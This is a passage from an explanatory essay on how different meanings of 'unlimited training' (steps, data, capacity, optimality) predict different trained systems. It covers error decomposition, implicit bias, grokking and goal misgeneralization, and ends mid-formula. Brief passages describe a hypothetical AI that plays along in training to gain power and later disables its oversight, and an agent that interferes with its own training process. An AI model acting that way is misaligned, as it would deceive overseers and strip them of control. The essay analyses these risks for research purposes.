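# What "unlimited training" means, and how its different meanings predict different AI systems

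## What training produces, and why people reason about training without end

Training is how a machine-learning system acquires its behaviour. Engineers choose a flexible mathematical function, a numerical score for how well the function does on some task, and a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the function to improve the score. They do not write the behaviour rule by rule. Chatbots and game-playing programs are both produced by versions of this process.

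"Unlimited training" is an idealisation in which a quantity that is finite in every real training run, such as the number of training steps or the amount of data, grows without bound. People often use it when they argue about what future AI systems will want. They commonly assume that a system trained long enough on a reward will end up maximising that reward, then ask what such a system would do to the people around it. Whether the assumption holds depends on what "long enough" means, and the phrase can have several meanings, which lead to different predictions about the resulting system.

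### Parameters, loss and the gradient step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for a given input. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes a deep learning system by four components: the architecture (the form of the function), the data, the objective, and the learning rule together with the parameters' starting values. Engineers can inspect all of these and record every parameter at every step, but the outcome is still hard to predict because the components interact in complicated ways.

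In supervised learning each item of data pairs an input with a correct answer, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the correct answers, so lower is better. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. A gradient step moves all the parameters a little way downhill:

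θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is all the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training repeats the step until somebody stops it.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) works through one step by hand. The goal is to raise a score, so the update adds the slope times the learning rate instead of subtracting it. The score is 10 − θ₁² − 3θ₂², and both parameters start at 1, which gives a score of 6 and slopes of −2 and −6. With a learning rate of 0.05, the step moves the parameters to θ₁ = 0.9 and θ₂ = 0.7 and raises the score to 7.72. Further steps move both parameters towards zero, where the score reaches its maximum of 10.

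That hill has one summit. On a landscape with several, the same procedure climbs the slope it starts on and may stop at a local optimum. This is a setting of the parameters that no small change improves, though a distant setting may be better.

### Policies, rewards and returns

Supervised learning needs correct answers, and for many tasks nobody has them. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for what the system did. Its standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which an agent, the system that acts, interacts with an environment over a series of time steps. At each step the environment is in some state, and the agent takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and produces a number called the reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, though some tasks have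 no end. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Usually the policy gives a probability for each action, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes those probabilities.

One of Santana's examples has two states, hard ground and sand. An agent on hard ground that chooses to move reaches the sand with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips and stays where it was. An agent that chooses to stay on the sand finds food and gets a reward of 1. Everything else gives a reward of 0. The best policy is to move when on hard ground and stay when on sand.

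To say "best" precisely, one needs a total. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less, and the expected return of a policy π is the average of that sum over all the chance involved, both in the environment and in the policy's own choices:

J(π) = E_π [ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and in a task without end it must be below 1. Otherwise a steady reward would add up to infinity, and any two policies that earned a steady reward would tie. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10, so staying on the sand forever is worth 10. Starting from hard ground, the best policy is worth about 8.8, because the crossing takes time and sometimes fails.

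Someone who knows all the probabilities in a small problem can compute the best policy exactly. In larger problems people usually know neither the probabilities nor even a full list of the states, and they train by trial and error. A policy-gradient method lets the current policy act for an episode and records what happened. It then goes back over the actions. If a high return followed an action, the method shifts the parameters so that the action becomes more probable in that state; if a negative return followed, it shifts them the other way. In symbols, for an action A that the agent took in state S and that a return of G followed, with learning rate α:

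θ_new = θ_old + α G ∇ ln π(A | S, θ_old)

One of Santana's exercises illustrates the size of these shifts. A four-legged robot either walks or jumps, depending on a sensor reading of the distance to the ground ahead. Its policy has two parameters, and at their current values the robot jumps with probability 73% when the reading is 3. If it jumps and gets a reward of 1, one update with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the probability of jumping at that reading to about 78%. If the reward were −1 instead, the update would lower the probability to about 68%.

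This rule multiplies a change to the parameters by the reward. The network that picks the actions need not receive the reward as an input, and the rule has no term for any goal the network might have.

### Behaviour and motivation

A policy's score in training depends only on what the policy does in training. Suppose the exit in every training maze is the only red object. A policy that seeks the exit and a policy that seeks red things will then make the same moves and collect the same return, so selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects, as Turner notes in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In a new maze with a grey exit at one end and a red bucket at the other, the two policies would go to opposite ends, but their training scores could not be used to tell beforehand which policy the run had produced.

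"Motivation" here means whatever inside a system explains its choices, and therefore predicts them in situations that were not in its training. The term does not imply that the system has feelings.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes where the reward came from reaching a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (in 102 trials, excluding those where the way to the gem ran through the line). In a second game, CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Langosco and colleagues call the reward that the designers trained on the intended objective,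 and the reward that the agent appears to optimise its behavioural objective. The same behaviour can fit more than one such objective. "Run to the right" and "run to the tall wall" both fit the basic CoinRun result, and it took further experiments to favour the first.

To test whether such agents follow colour more than shape, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a smaller maze, where a run took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours. The first 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the selection of training mazes. All learned to reach a yellow line, but when offered a yellow gem or a green line, many took the line and others took the gem. Their choices probably depended on which colour channel they used, more than on shape. A screen makes yellow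 out of red and green light, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red channel or the green one. Both work perfectly in training, and chance determines which one an agent ends up using. Among 512 other agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was both highly capable and strongly inclined to pick a white gem over a yellow line.

These are toy mazes, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek wonder whether what agents learn in such a simple environment should be called a generalisation. But they trained each of the first 100 agents for 10 million steps to make sure it had converged, so the differences among the agents are hard to attribute to some of them having trained too little.

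The general name for this is underspecification. The training distribution, meaning how likely each situation is to turn up during training, does not single out one solution. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, stress that many parameter settings can reach equally low loss, and that some may compute their answers in quite different ways and so diverge on unfamiliar inputs. These differences matter more in systems more capable than a maze-runner. The post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* compares an AI that wants high scores, an AI that wants long-run power and plays along in training to get it, and an AI with a bundle of habits tuned to the training tasks. All three can show the same behavior in training if that behavior scores best. Once deployed, the power-seeker may try to disable the systems that oversee it, while the third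 AI's habits are unlikely to produce a competent plan of that kind.

### Why people reason from limits

A real training run involves many specific details, such as the random seed, the learning rate, the order of the data, and when someone decided the model was good enough. Nobody can calculate from these details what the finished network will do in a new situation, and for a system that does not exist yet, nobody even knows the details.

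Taking a limit can make training easier to analyze. Simon and colleagues compare this to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which also describes ordinary amounts of gas well. In training, each gradient step normally uses a sample of the data, called a batch. As the batch size grows without bound, the sampling noise disappears and the step follows the average gradient over the whole training distribution. As the learning rate shrinks to zero, the jerky path through parameter space becomes a smooth curve. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, a few large-scale quantities can stand in for the individual weights. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes how this makes the course of training mathematically tractable.

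People also reason about endless training because it lets them prove theorems. For example, REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, is guaranteed to converge to a local optimum of expected return as the number of episodes grows without limit, if the learning rate falls on a suitable schedule. Some safety researchers hope to prove much more. The alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is working towards "asymptotic guarantees", proofs that a system will meet a specification if the process that produces it gets enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. The team chose this approach because it thinks experiments on today's models may be too weak as evidence about safety, while full formal verification may be too hard.

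Taking a limit can remove the behavior one wanted to study, and infinite width is the clearest example. The first theorists to study the training of infinitely wide networks scaled the starting weights by one over the square root of the width, which keeps the signals inside the network from blowing up. They found that the weights and internal representations then hardly move during training, although the output changes a great deal. Theorists call this the "lazy" regime. A network in this regime learns no features of its data, yet learning features is much of what real networks do. Scaling the last layer down faster, by one over the width, gives a different infinite network that does learn features. "Infinitely wide" can therefore describe different systems, depending on how the other quantities scale. The same contrast appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment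 with 200 neurons in which a small multiplier on the output made the weights align with the features of the task, while a large one left them almost where they began, even though the loss still fell.

A limit theorem alone also doesn't establish how long convergence takes or what errors remain before then. UK AISI's guarantees would usually be of a success rate of 1 − ε, for some small ε, and would need separate evidence that training converges. Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed over the data, but a sufficiently advanced model might be able to choose where they occur.

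A commenter on *clarifying inner alignment terminology*, an Alignment Forum post, observes that a model can always reach perfect loss on a finite set of data by memorising the answers, so perfect loss hardly shows that the model is trying to do what people want.

### Five readings of one sentence

Both halves of the sentence "trained long enough, it will maximise reward" are ambiguous. "Maximise reward" can describe what the system does or what it is trying to achieve, and the red-object mazes show how much these can differ. "Trained long enough" has five readings. It may mean unlimited steps, with the same procedure running forever. It may also mean unlimited data, or unlimited model capacity, where capacity is the range of functions the model can represent. Statisticians split a trained model's shortfall into separate errors, and steps, data and capacity affect different ones. The fourth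 reading is that the search has found the global optimum, a policy that no other beats on the training objective. The fifth is that the policy is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it has the highest expected reward given a stated prior, an assignment of probabilities to the environments the system might be in. The first three readings make a quantity infinite without specifying what policy results, while the last two specify how good the policy is, whether or not any training procedure ever reaches it.

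## How to state which quantity is unlimited and what is held fixed

People who appeal to unlimited training usually name one thing that grows and leave the rest of the set-up vague. The appeal becomes precise once we write down which quantity grows, give everything else a definite finite value, and ask which part of the trained system's shortfall then disappears. The standard way of dividing up that shortfall is easiest to follow in supervised learning.

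### Three parts of the shortfall

The expected risk of a model f, written E(f), is its average loss over the whole training distribution. Engineers can't compute it exactly because they have only a finite number n of examples from that distribution. The average loss on those n examples is the empirical risk, E_n(f). Training lowers the empirical risk, and people hope that it lowers the expected risk too.

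Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, compare four models:

- f*, which has the lowest expected risk of any function whatever
- f_F, which has the lowest expected risk within F, the family of functions that the chosen network can represent (the population optimum for that network)
- f_n, which has the lowest empirical risk within F (the empirical optimum)
- f_trained, the model that the training run actually returns

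The excess error of the trained model is E(f_trained) − E(f*). Adding and subtracting the risks of the two models in between splits it into three brackets:

E(f_trained) − E(f*) = [E(f_F) − E(f*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f_F)] + [E(f_trained) − E(f_n)]

In order, the brackets are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. So far this is only arithmetic, and it holds for any loss and any training algorithm. (Bottou and Bousquet also average each bracket over the random choice of examples.)

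Approximation error comes from the limits of the network. Unlimited capacity removes it, provided the growing family of networks gets arbitrarily close to f*. Estimation error comes from having a sample instead of the whole distribution, and for a fixed network of the usual kind, unlimited data removes it. Optimisation error comes from an unfinished or unsuccessful search for f_n. Unlimited steps don't always remove it, because a run can stay in a poor local optimum forever.

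Optimisation error can also be negative, because a model with higher risk on the sample than the empirical optimum may have lower risk on the full distribution. In that case more training makes the model worse, which is why engineers often stop early. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures optimisation error on the training sample, where it cannot be negative. The equation then becomes an inequality, in which the average excess error is at most the sum of the approximation error, the optimisation error, and twice the average size of the largest gap between expected and empirical risk for any function in the family. Anyone who argues from low training loss to good performance needs some reason to think that gap is small.

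### A worked example

Suppose the lowest possible error on a task is 0.05, the best model in the class has error 0.08, the empirical optimum has error 0.11, and the trained model has error 0.15. All four figures are averages over the training distribution. The approximation error is 0.03, the estimation error is 0.03 and the optimisation error is 0.04, which add up to an excess error of 0.10.

| What becomes unlimited | What it removes | Error left if the other parts do not change |
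|---|---|---|
| Steps, with a successful search | Optimisation error, 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Data | Estimation error, 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Capacity | Approximation error, 0.03 | 0.12 |
| All three, with a successful search | All of the excess, 0.10 | 0.05 |

The 0.05 remains because some inputs don't determine their answers. The start of a sentence, for instance, rarely fixes the next word.

The 0.11 for steps is reliable, because the empirical optimum depends only on the network and the data, not on the number of steps. (Its error on the training examples could be zero.) The two figures of 0.12 are less reliable. More data changes the loss that the algorithm minimises, so the search may go better or worse. A bigger network changes both the search and the estimation error.

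The table has no row for "unlimited compute" because computing time can be used for more steps or for more capacity. Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale when the number of examples is what limits it, and large-scale when computing time is. By that definition, training a gigantic network with unlimited computing time on a finite dataset is a small-scale problem. They find that when computing time is the limit, it can be better to leave the optimisation unfinished and use the time on more examples. In their analysis, which covers models with a convex loss, the algorithms that use one random example per step were the worst at minimising training loss but performed best on new data. So a well-run training run may not be moving towards the empirical optimum, and an argument that assumes it gets there needs a reason for that assumption.

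### More capacity on the same data

A larger family contains more functions that fit the sample by accident. For a simple family with d adjustable parameters, Bottou and Bousquet give this bound:

estimation error + optimisation error ≤ c (ρ + √(d/n))

Here c is a constant and ρ is how far above the lowest possible empirical risk training stopped. With n fixed, the bound gets worse as d grows. In the worked example, a much larger network might lower the risk of the best model in the class to 0.05 while raising the risk of the empirical optimum to 0.14. The larger network would eliminate the approximation error but perform worse. The bound also doesn't change if d and n both double, so "unlimited data and unlimited capacity" is incomplete without how fast each one grows.

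This is an upper bound, though, and real models often do much better. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that such bounds can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains that once a linear model has more parameters than examples, infinitely many parameter settings fit the data perfectly. There is then no single empirical optimum, and the estimation error depends on which solution the training algorithm picks. This helps explain "double descent", described in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, in which test error falls as capacity grows, climbs to a peak near the size at which training error first reaches zero, and then falls again. The peak also depends on the training method. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena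 Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers don't expect the peak when training uses early stopping, and it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models scale.

For language models, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) turned the decomposition into a formula with measured constants. With N parameters and D tokens of text (a token is a word or piece of a word), the fitted loss was

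L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 estimates the loss that no model can avoid. The models in that study saw most of their text about once, so more steps meant more data, and the last term covers both estimation and optimisation error. For Chinchilla, the study's main model, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a capacity term of about 0.08 and a data term of about 0.16. Unlimited capacity alone would therefore have removed about a third of the loss above 1.69. But the formula isn't evidence that extra capacity never hurts, because the researchers ruled that out by assuming that the data term depends only on D.

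In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the data at 200 million tokens and put no limit on computing. With the standard recipe, too many passes over the data made the loss rise, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes for each size. The best loss they reached this way was 3.75. They then raised the weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters towards zero, to as much as 30 times the usual value. With this change, the loss fell steadily as model size increased, on a curve that levels off at 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

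They also let the number of models grow. Averaging the outputs of infinitely many separately trained models, each with 300 million parameters, would give 3.34, and three such models already beat the projected 3.43. The settings that suited a single model were not the best for a large group, and retuning them lowered 3.34 to 3.27. Letting both the number and size of the models grow gave 3.17.

These limits are all extrapolated from four model sizes and groups of at most five models, so their second decimal place may be unreliable. Still, the limit for "infinite compute on 200 million tokens" clearly differed depending on which quantity grew, and even on whether the researchers held the training settings fixed or retuned them.

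### Outside the training distribution

The decomposition measures all four models' errors on the distribution that supplied the training examples, and doesn't measure their errors on any other. In the mazes where the exit was always the only red object, a policy that seeks exits and a policy that seeks red things can both have zero approximation, estimation and optimisation error. Taking every limit in the table doesn't distinguish between the two policies, and neither does an infinite supply of such mazes.

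Reinforcement learning has its own versions of the three errors. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, study the natural policy gradient, a variant of the policy-gradient method that rescales each update. After T updates, and leaving out constants, the expected return falls short of the best possible by at most

√[(κ ε_stat + D ε_approx) / (1 − γ)³] + 1 / [(1 − γ)√T]

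Here ε_stat is the error from estimating values with limited samples, which shrinks with more samples. The approximation error ε_approx depends on the class of policies, κ depends on the features the policy uses, and γ is the discount factor. Only the final term shrinks as T grows. If the policy class and the number of samples per update stay fixed, everything under the first square root can remain even if the algorithm runs forever.

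The factor D compares how often an optimal policy visits each state with how often training does. Jiao and colleagues have a similar coverage factor in a bound for a different method. Their factor is infinite if the system can reach situations that training never produces, and the bound then gives no guarantee, however small the three errors are.

### Turner's questions

Alex Turner, who wrote *Reward is not the optimization target*, raised a set of questions about limit arguments during an online discussion of whether reinforcement learning produces agents that care about reward. Another participant had considered the fallback position that such algorithms might well produce reward-caring agents if run until convergence, but that nobody will run them that long in practice. Turner agreed with the practical point, but argued that the limit often doesn't make sense for an agent that learns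 by acting in the real world. Convergence theorems require the agent to explore thoroughly, and an agent that tried every available action even once would soon destroy itself.

He then asked what anyone who still wants to use the limit is assuming, and what an unlimited run would consist of, given that the sun will die in finite time. On its own, this objection would rule out every infinite idealisation, including the ideal gas law. I think it is weak unless convergence needs vastly more time than is available.

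 One way round it is to assume a fixed distribution of training data, which leads to Turner's next question: which distribution?

"Infinite data" can contain different kinds of examples in any proportions. Suppose 99% of the training mazes are of one kind and 1% are of another. A network too small to master both does best by specialising in the common kind, so reversing the proportions changes which kind it should specialise in, even though both datasets are infinite. If the network is large enough to master both and training finds a solution that does, the proportions stop mattering, as long as neither is zero.

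Turner also asks whether the agent can stop or modify the learning process. An agent that could set its own learning rate to zero would keep its current parameters forever. Convergence theorems would then no longer apply, because they hold only if the update rule keeps running as specified. Such interference is easy to rule out for an agent that can only move around a simulated maze, but much harder to rule out for one that can write to the computers that train it.

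His last question is whether data goes to infinity before time, after it, or along with it, since the order can change the result.

In the same discussion, Turner and the other participant disagreed about what counts as the training algorithm. The other participant thought that developers who stop a run when a second score looks good are in effect training on the sum of the two scores. Turner replied that no gradient flows from the second score, and that picking the best of 12 runs supplies less than four bits of selection, which is less than four yes-or-no choices would supply. That seems right for a single choice among 12 runs, but developers who repeat the process over many rounds would apply more selection.

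### A checklist

Together, the decomposition and Turner's questions give six things to ask of any argument from unlimited training:

1. What grows: steps, data, capacity, or something else? Or does the argument simply assume an optimal policy?
2. What stays fixed, and do the training settings stay fixed too or get retuned along the way?
3. If several quantities grow, in what order, or at what relative rates?
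4. From which distribution do the situations come, and can the agent's own actions change it?
5. Which algorithm does the training, who decides when it stops, and can the agent interfere with it?
6. Is the conclusion about behaviour or about motivation?

For an agent in the red-exit mazes, one precise version of "trained long enough, the agent will maximise reward" is: "As the number of REINFORCE updates goes to infinity, with the network, the reward and the distribution of mazes fixed, a suitable learning-rate schedule, and no way for the agent to affect its training, the agent's expected return in those mazes converges to a local optimum." Theory supports this version under the usual technical conditions. Replacing "a local optimum" with "the maximum" requires showing that the network can represent a policy that achieves the maximum and that the search finds one. A claim about mazes with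 grey exits needs either a different training distribution or a reason to expect one kind of generalisation over another. A claim that the agent wants reward needs an argument for why this algorithm would produce a reward-seeker, since a policy that seeks red objects earns the same return.

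## Unlimited steps on a fixed dataset

Suppose engineers run the optimiser forever on a fixed dataset. If many models fit the data perfectly, the result depends on the training algorithm's implicit bias, its tendency to settle on some of these models rather than others.

Suppose a model with two weights scores objects in a maze by adding w₁ if the object is red and w₂ if it is an exit. Every exit in training is red, and the correct score for a red exit is 2, so the squared loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Any two weights that add up to 2 give zero loss. The loss has the same slope in both weights, so gradient descent always changes them by the same amount. From (0, 0) it reaches (1, 1), the zero-loss solution closest to the origin (the minimum-norm solution). From (2, −2) it reaches (3, −1). The first model gives a grey exit a score of 1, and the second gives it −1. The gradient is zero at both endpoints,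 so further steps would change neither model.

### Weights that never settle

Classifiers usually train on a different loss, called the logistic loss when there are two classes and cross-entropy when there are more. The network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. Finite logits can't make that probability exactly 1, so the loss can always fall further.

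The loss exp(−w), for a single weight w, has the same property and is easy to solve. Under gradient flow, meaning gradient descent with a vanishingly small learning rate, w rises at the rate exp(−w). That means exp(w) rises at a constant rate of 1. Starting from w = 0,

exp(w) = 1 + t, so w = log(1 + t) and the loss is 1/(1 + t).

After a million time units, w is about 13.8 and the loss is one in a million. After a billion, w is about 20.7. The weight never converges, so training never produces a final model. If a positive w means a correct classification, the model classifies correctly from the first instant, and later training only makes it more confident.

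With several weights, their direction matters too, because it determines where the boundary between the classes lies. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers on data that some flat boundary separates perfectly. Usually many boundaries do so. They proved that the weights behave as

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector ŵ gives the maximum-margin boundary, the one whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible. The loss function doesn't mention margins. But an example's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so eventually only the examples nearest the boundary have any influence. The starting weights don't affect the final direction, unlike in the maze example, and neither does the learning rate if it is small enough.

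The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only in proportion to 1/log t. Halving that error requires squaring the training time, for instance from a million steps to a trillion. An argument that relies on the limiting direction may therefore have little bearing on any run that somebody will carry out. The limit also depends on the algorithm. On a small dataset, gradient descent approached the maximum-margin boundary, but Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each parameter, had not done so after two million passes over the data.

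The theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, but Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a network that classified small photographs. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the training error fell from 4% to zero and the error on new photographs fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss rose because the network's weights had grown, so it assigned higher probabilities to its remaining wrong answers.

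When the labels contain noise, unlimited training can give a worse result than stopping earlier. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses linear classifiers with more parameters than examples and partly random labels. If gradient descent runs forever, it fits every label, including the wrong ones, and its expected loss on new data grows without bound. If it stops at the right moment, its expected loss approaches the best possible as the dataset grows. The proof uses the true parameters to choose that moment, so it shows that the best number of steps in this setting is finite but doesn't give a practical way to find it.

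### Grokking

In the photograph experiment, longer training refined a solution that already worked, but it can also replace one kind of solution with another. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to fill in the table for division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. The network saw half of the table's entries, with every number shown as an arbitrary symbol, and answered nearly all of those correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000, then rose to nearly perfect by about step 1,000,000. They named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

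The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. When the network trained on about 25–30% of a table of ways to combine permutations of five objects, cutting that share by one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised the training entries but did not generalise within the allotted 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table.

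Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch by competition between two kinds of circuit, their word for a mechanism inside the network that computes answers. One kind memorises entries and training builds it quickly. The other computes the general rule and takes longer to form. Their networks trained with weight decay, which in effect adds a penalty on large parameters to the loss:

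total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × (parameter norm)²

Cross-entropy alone keeps falling as the logits grow, as in the one-weight example, but the penalty increases with the size of the weights that produce them. A circuit is "efficient" if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one, even though the network already answers every training example correctly.

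Efficiency depends on the size of the dataset. A memorising circuit needs more parameter norm for each extra entry, but a circuit that computes the rule handles new entries with no extra norm. Varma and colleagues confirmed both patterns on addition modulo 113, using networks trained on random labels (which can only memorise) and networks trained on plentiful data. They therefore expected a critical dataset size, below which memorising needs less norm and endless training should favour it.

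To test this, they took networks that had already learned the full table perfectly and continued training them on a small part of it. Although the networks already had every remaining answer right, further training on a subset below a certain size destroyed the general solution, and accuracy on the removed entries fell to nearly zero. The strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy, as the theory predicted. They also looked for networks near the critical size that would end up with a mixture of both circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, including one that levelled off at 83% test accuracy. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of these would have generalised fully with more training, so even a plateau lasting millions of passes may not be the limit.

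These results show that whether a network ends up learning the rule after long training depends partly on the amount of data and the penalty on the weights.

### Later work on the delay

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used none in their division run. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) found that without weight decay, rounding error often prevents grokking. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about one eight-millionth to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. Once the correct logit leads the others by about 16, the computed loss is therefore exactly zero, and the gradient through the correct answer disappears. In the one-weight example, this would happen after roughly eight million time units. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) treats this "softmax collapse" as a general hazard of overtraining.

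Prieto's team trained networks on 40% of the addition table modulo 113 without weight decay. With the ordinary softmax, accuracy on new entries stayed at chance. When they replaced the softmax's exponentials with a slower-growing function, the same networks grokked, even though their weights grew substantially. So the idealised run and the run on a real computer had different outcomes.

They also found that during the delay after a network reached 100% training accuracy, most of each update just scaled up its logits, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. When they removed that part of the update, the networks generalised without the long delay.

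*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) measures how long the delay lasts across 384 combinations of settings on modular arithmetic. In the fitted formula, doubling the data made generalisation arrive about four times sooner, while doubling the network's width made it arrive only 1.2 times sooner. Nearly all networks with a weight decay of at least 1.0 generalised within 150,000 steps, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that below a threshold of about 1.0 the memorising solution is stable, so extra training would not help. The evidence for this is weak. Only 192 combinations were at or above the threshold, so at least 105 of the 297 runs that generalised were below it. The runs that hadn't generalised by the 150,000-step limit might also have done so with more training, since the original division run took nearly a million steps.

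More data can increase the number of steps a network needs to generalise. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to fill in the table of scores that a standard algorithm computes when it aligns two short strings of letters. The networks generalised in the fewest steps with a medium-sized dataset and took longer with larger datasets. Experiments on simpler rules suggest that this is partly because small samples contain accidental regularities that help a network learn the rule, and these fade as the sample grows. For three-digit multiplication, however, extra data helped at first and then made little difference.

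Something similar to grokking may happen in language models. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) compared performance on grammatical test sentences whose key phrase had appeared in a stretch of the training text with performance on sentences whose key phrase had not. Performance on the unseen phrases lagged behind for five grammatical phenomena. But language models are trained on most of their text only a few times, so this is only analogous to the fixed-data case.

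### In-context learning that fades

Longer training can also make a network less general. In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from examples in the input, with no change to the weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a task that a network could solve either this way or from memory. The data came from 1,600 kinds of handwritten character, with 20 images of each. Every input contained eight labeled images and a ninth whose label the network had to predict. Three of the eight were the same kind of character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each kind of character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorize the labels in its weights.

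To find out which method a network used, the researchers randomly relabeled the characters 0 or 1 for each input, so only a network that read the labels from its input could beat chance. In the main 12-layer network, this ability emerged, peaked and faded while the training loss kept falling. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps, whereas an earlier experiment with the same settings had stopped at 500,000, before the peak, and so had missed the decline.

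Singh and colleagues describe the fading as the opposite of grokking. Deeper networks did not prevent it, and more character types only slowed it. A moderate penalty on the weights seemed to stop it for as long as they trained. This fits the circuit-efficiency account if copying from the input needs less parameter norm than storing thousands of labels. They did not test large language models, whose training data is far more varied.

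The solution that remains still depends partly on the input, at least in the smaller networks studied in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025). Those networks ended up remembering which label belonged to each character, but could produce it only if the label also appeared somewhere in the input. This strategy used much of the same circuitry as the in-context learning it replaced. In-context learning persisted after a small change to the data, which made the input include the exact image used in the question rather than just another image of the same character.

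For some tasks, there is a mathematical reason why the general solution has to disappear. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) examines a problem in which each task is a hidden list of five numbers. The learner sees seven noisy input-output pairs generated from the list and has to predict the output for an eighth input. In the paper's main example, all the training data come from 16 such lists. The predictor with the lowest possible training loss then uses only those 16 lists, weighting each by how well it fits the seven pairs. The general solution, ordinary regression on the seven pairs, is better for a new list but has a higher loss on the training tasks.

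Turnbull and Simon show that a learner with fixed features first approximates the regression solution, then moves to the 16-list solution as it learns finer details of the training tasks. (In their theory, this happens as the number of examples from the 16 lists grows, not the number of steps.) In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) observed the same change in transformers during training. The general solution here is a partly learned version of the memorising one, so it disappears if optimisation runs to completion.

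### Zero loss and motivation

Zero training loss does not show that a network pursues the training objective. A lookup-table policy, which stores an action for each situation and follows no general rule, can also reach zero loss. The division network had almost perfect training accuracy both at step 1,000, when it had memorised entries, and at step 1,000,000, when it had generalised. Neither memorising nor generalising requires the network to represent its loss or have the goal of reducing it.

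Reducing the loss further doesn't bring the network any closer to having low loss as a goal, either. In the one-weight example, the loss falls a thousandfold between a million and a billion time units, but no classification changes. The loss keeps falling because the optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce it, which doesn't imply that the network itself has that goal.

On inputs outside the dataset, then, any prediction about what the network will do has to come from the implicit bias, together with explicit penalties such as weight decay. The bias may favour the wrong solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider a simple, misaligned solution and a complex, aligned one, and compare them using a result from Bayesian statistics. With n examples, each solution has an approximate cost of

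n × loss + λ × log n

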